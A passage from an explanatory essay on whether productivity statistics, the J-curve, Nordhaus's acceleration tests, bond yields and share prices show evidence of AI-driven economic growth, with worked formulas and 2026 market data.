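|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu (0.66% over ten years) | 204 | 816 |
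| 0.5 | Cowen | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | Goldman Sachs | under 1 | 1.8 |

Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, so national statistics will never confirm it, but they could refute it by showing a much larger gain that only AI could explain.

These waits are optimistic. After n years, the gain has only about an even chance of passing the test, because random dips in productivity can hide it. An 80% chance requires waiting roughly twice as long as the table shows. The formula also assumes that random variation in one year doesn't affect the next, that AI's whole gain arrives at once, and that economists know the old trend exactly.

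The last assumption matters most. If economists have to estimate the old trend from m earlier years, the gain has to exceed

2σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

With σ at 1 and the twelve years from 2007 to 2019 as the baseline, the threshold never falls below 0.58 points, however large n becomes. A gain of 0.5 points would therefore never pass it. A longer baseline wouldn't help, because the trend changed over the longer period.

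Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. That gain of 0.8 points falls short of the 0.96-point threshold for a period of less than seven years. It would pass if σ were 0.5, but AI would still be an unlikely explanation for most of it, since the period began three years before ChatGPT's release.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its productivity figures. In March 2026 it raised its estimate of productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first reported. That revision is three times the yearly effect Acemoglu estimates for AI. December's revision, from 2.1% to 2.4%, was larger.

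### The productivity J-curve

Productivity may also grow slowly at first because firms are preparing to use AI. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to retrain people and redesign its work. Statisticians count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the new way of working as output.

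Productivity statistics can first understate and then overstate a firm's progress with AI. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. If five of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI, output drops to 95 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. If all 100 return to their usual work the next year and are 10% faster than before the reorganisation, output rises to 110 and measured productivity grows by 16%.

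A weak productivity figure therefore fits the J-curve as well as it fits Acemoglu's forecast. Judging by past technologies, weak figures could last for decades without contradicting the J-curve. AI Frontiers puts the delay before productivity gains at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports that after computers spread, productivity grew by 3.6% a year instead of 1.7% for about eight years from the mid-1990s, which left it 14% above the old trend.

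But unmeasured investment can't hide a large productivity gain for long, because it lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms devote the same share to reorganisation every year, measured productivity is too low but grows at the right rate. To hide a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by about 1.5% of GDP every year. After five years it would be 7.5% of GDP, or $2.4 trillion a year in today's economy, whereas investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. Hiding a gain of 0.5 points a year would require about $800 billion a year by the fifth year, which is more plausible.

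Forecasters who expect faster change also have less time in which they can attribute missing productivity gains to a delay. Expecting growth above 20% by 2030 is inconsistent with expecting a twenty-year delay. Goldman Sachs can cite a delay for longer, because its ten-year forecast period begins only after widespread adoption.

There is little sign yet that most firms have entered the initial decline of the J-curve. If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had reorganised their companies around AI, more of them should have noticed a change in productivity, even a fall. The best evidence for a J-curve would be records of individual firms whose output per hour fell as they reorganised and then rose above that of similar firms.

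### Nordhaus's tests for an acceleration

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus examined whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which computing makes growth accelerate without limit. According to Cunningham's summary, if it were, growth should already be speeding up and the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising. Nordhaus found little evidence that a singularity was near.

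The 2026 figures show no clear acceleration in productivity, which is growing barely faster than its average since 1947. The evidence for a rising capital share is stronger. Labour's share is at a record low, and corporations outside finance made 18.7% more profit per unit of output than a year earlier. However, labour's share had been falling for decades before generative AI, and some of the latest profits come from selling chips and computing power to companies building data centres, so they could disappear if construction stopped.

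Growth driven by computing should be easiest when computers keep getting cheaper, but Baker reports that their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after earlier falls. Demand for chips has exceeded supply. The rise is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that a given level of AI performance gets 13 times cheaper each year, because better algorithms get more out of the same machine. The official price of computers is therefore a poor guide to the price of AI.

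### What interest rates imply

Bond prices, unlike productivity statistics, depend on what investors expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected explosive growth soon, long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would already be high. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that on this argument, a serious risk that AI kills everyone would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

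A standard formula for the real rate combines the two effects:

r = ρ + ηg + m

Here g is expected growth in consumption and m is the yearly chance of extinction. ρ (the discount rate) and η (the preference for steady consumption) have the same meanings as in Korinek and Suh's formula. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

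Investors' uncertainty makes the effect much smaller than an average of those two rates would suggest. Suppose they see a 10% chance of ten years of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2% growth. In the boom they would end up fourteen times richer, so an extra $100 from a bond would mean little to them. They value the bond almost entirely for what it pays in the other 90% of cases, which makes it about 9% cheaper. Over ten years, that raises its yield by only one percentage point, from 3% to 4%. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade would have nearly the same effect. At a 50% chance of the boom, the yield would exceed 9%.

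Real rates hadn't risen when Cunningham described the argument in October 2025, but they have since. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, gave a slightly higher figure four days later. Baker puts the rise in nominal yields over the year to October at about one percentage point. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the increase between February and September was in real rates, so investors weren't mainly worrying about inflation.

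By the calculation above, a one-point rise would follow if investors went from ignoring explosive growth to giving it a 10% chance. That would be a big change of mind, but other causes could easily explain the whole rise. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for 2025. Investors want higher returns to buy so many bonds, especially while the American government is borrowing about 6% of GDP a year. Baker suspects that investors simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep its rates higher.

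Heavy borrowing for data centres shows that AI companies expect large profits, but not that anyone expects explosive growth. Klein argues that real interest rates in August were still lower than they should be even in a productivity boom like that of the 1990s.

Economists also dispute whether fast growth would raise rates at all. The formula assumes everyone shares in the growth. An office worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, even if she expects the country to get richer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that such precautionary saving could hold rates down for some years. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people compete to buy claims on AI's future earnings, which drives rates up. In the other, the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

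Share prices are harder still to interpret. A simple formula for the value of a share is its yearly dividend divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate of dividends. If AI raises r and g by the same amount, the price doesn't change. So although the stock market has not risen as fast as AI 2027 predicted, this is weak evidence about growth.

Market prices could also be wrong, or slow to adjust. Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress, and investors may have made the same mistake. Enough bets against long-term bonds by people who expect explosive growth would correct the price, but such a bet could lose money for years before it paid off, and a fund manager's clients might not wait. The winnings would also be worth little to investors who were about to become fourteen times richer anyway, and nothing to them if they were about to die. A Reuters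 columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets may be adjusting to AI spending plans, which would mean that they had lagged behind the news.

Even slow markets provide some evidence, because many well-informed people have money at stake. Yields near 3% make it unlikely that investors are confident in GATE's default run, in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, but investors could still be giving explosive growth a chance of a few per cent.
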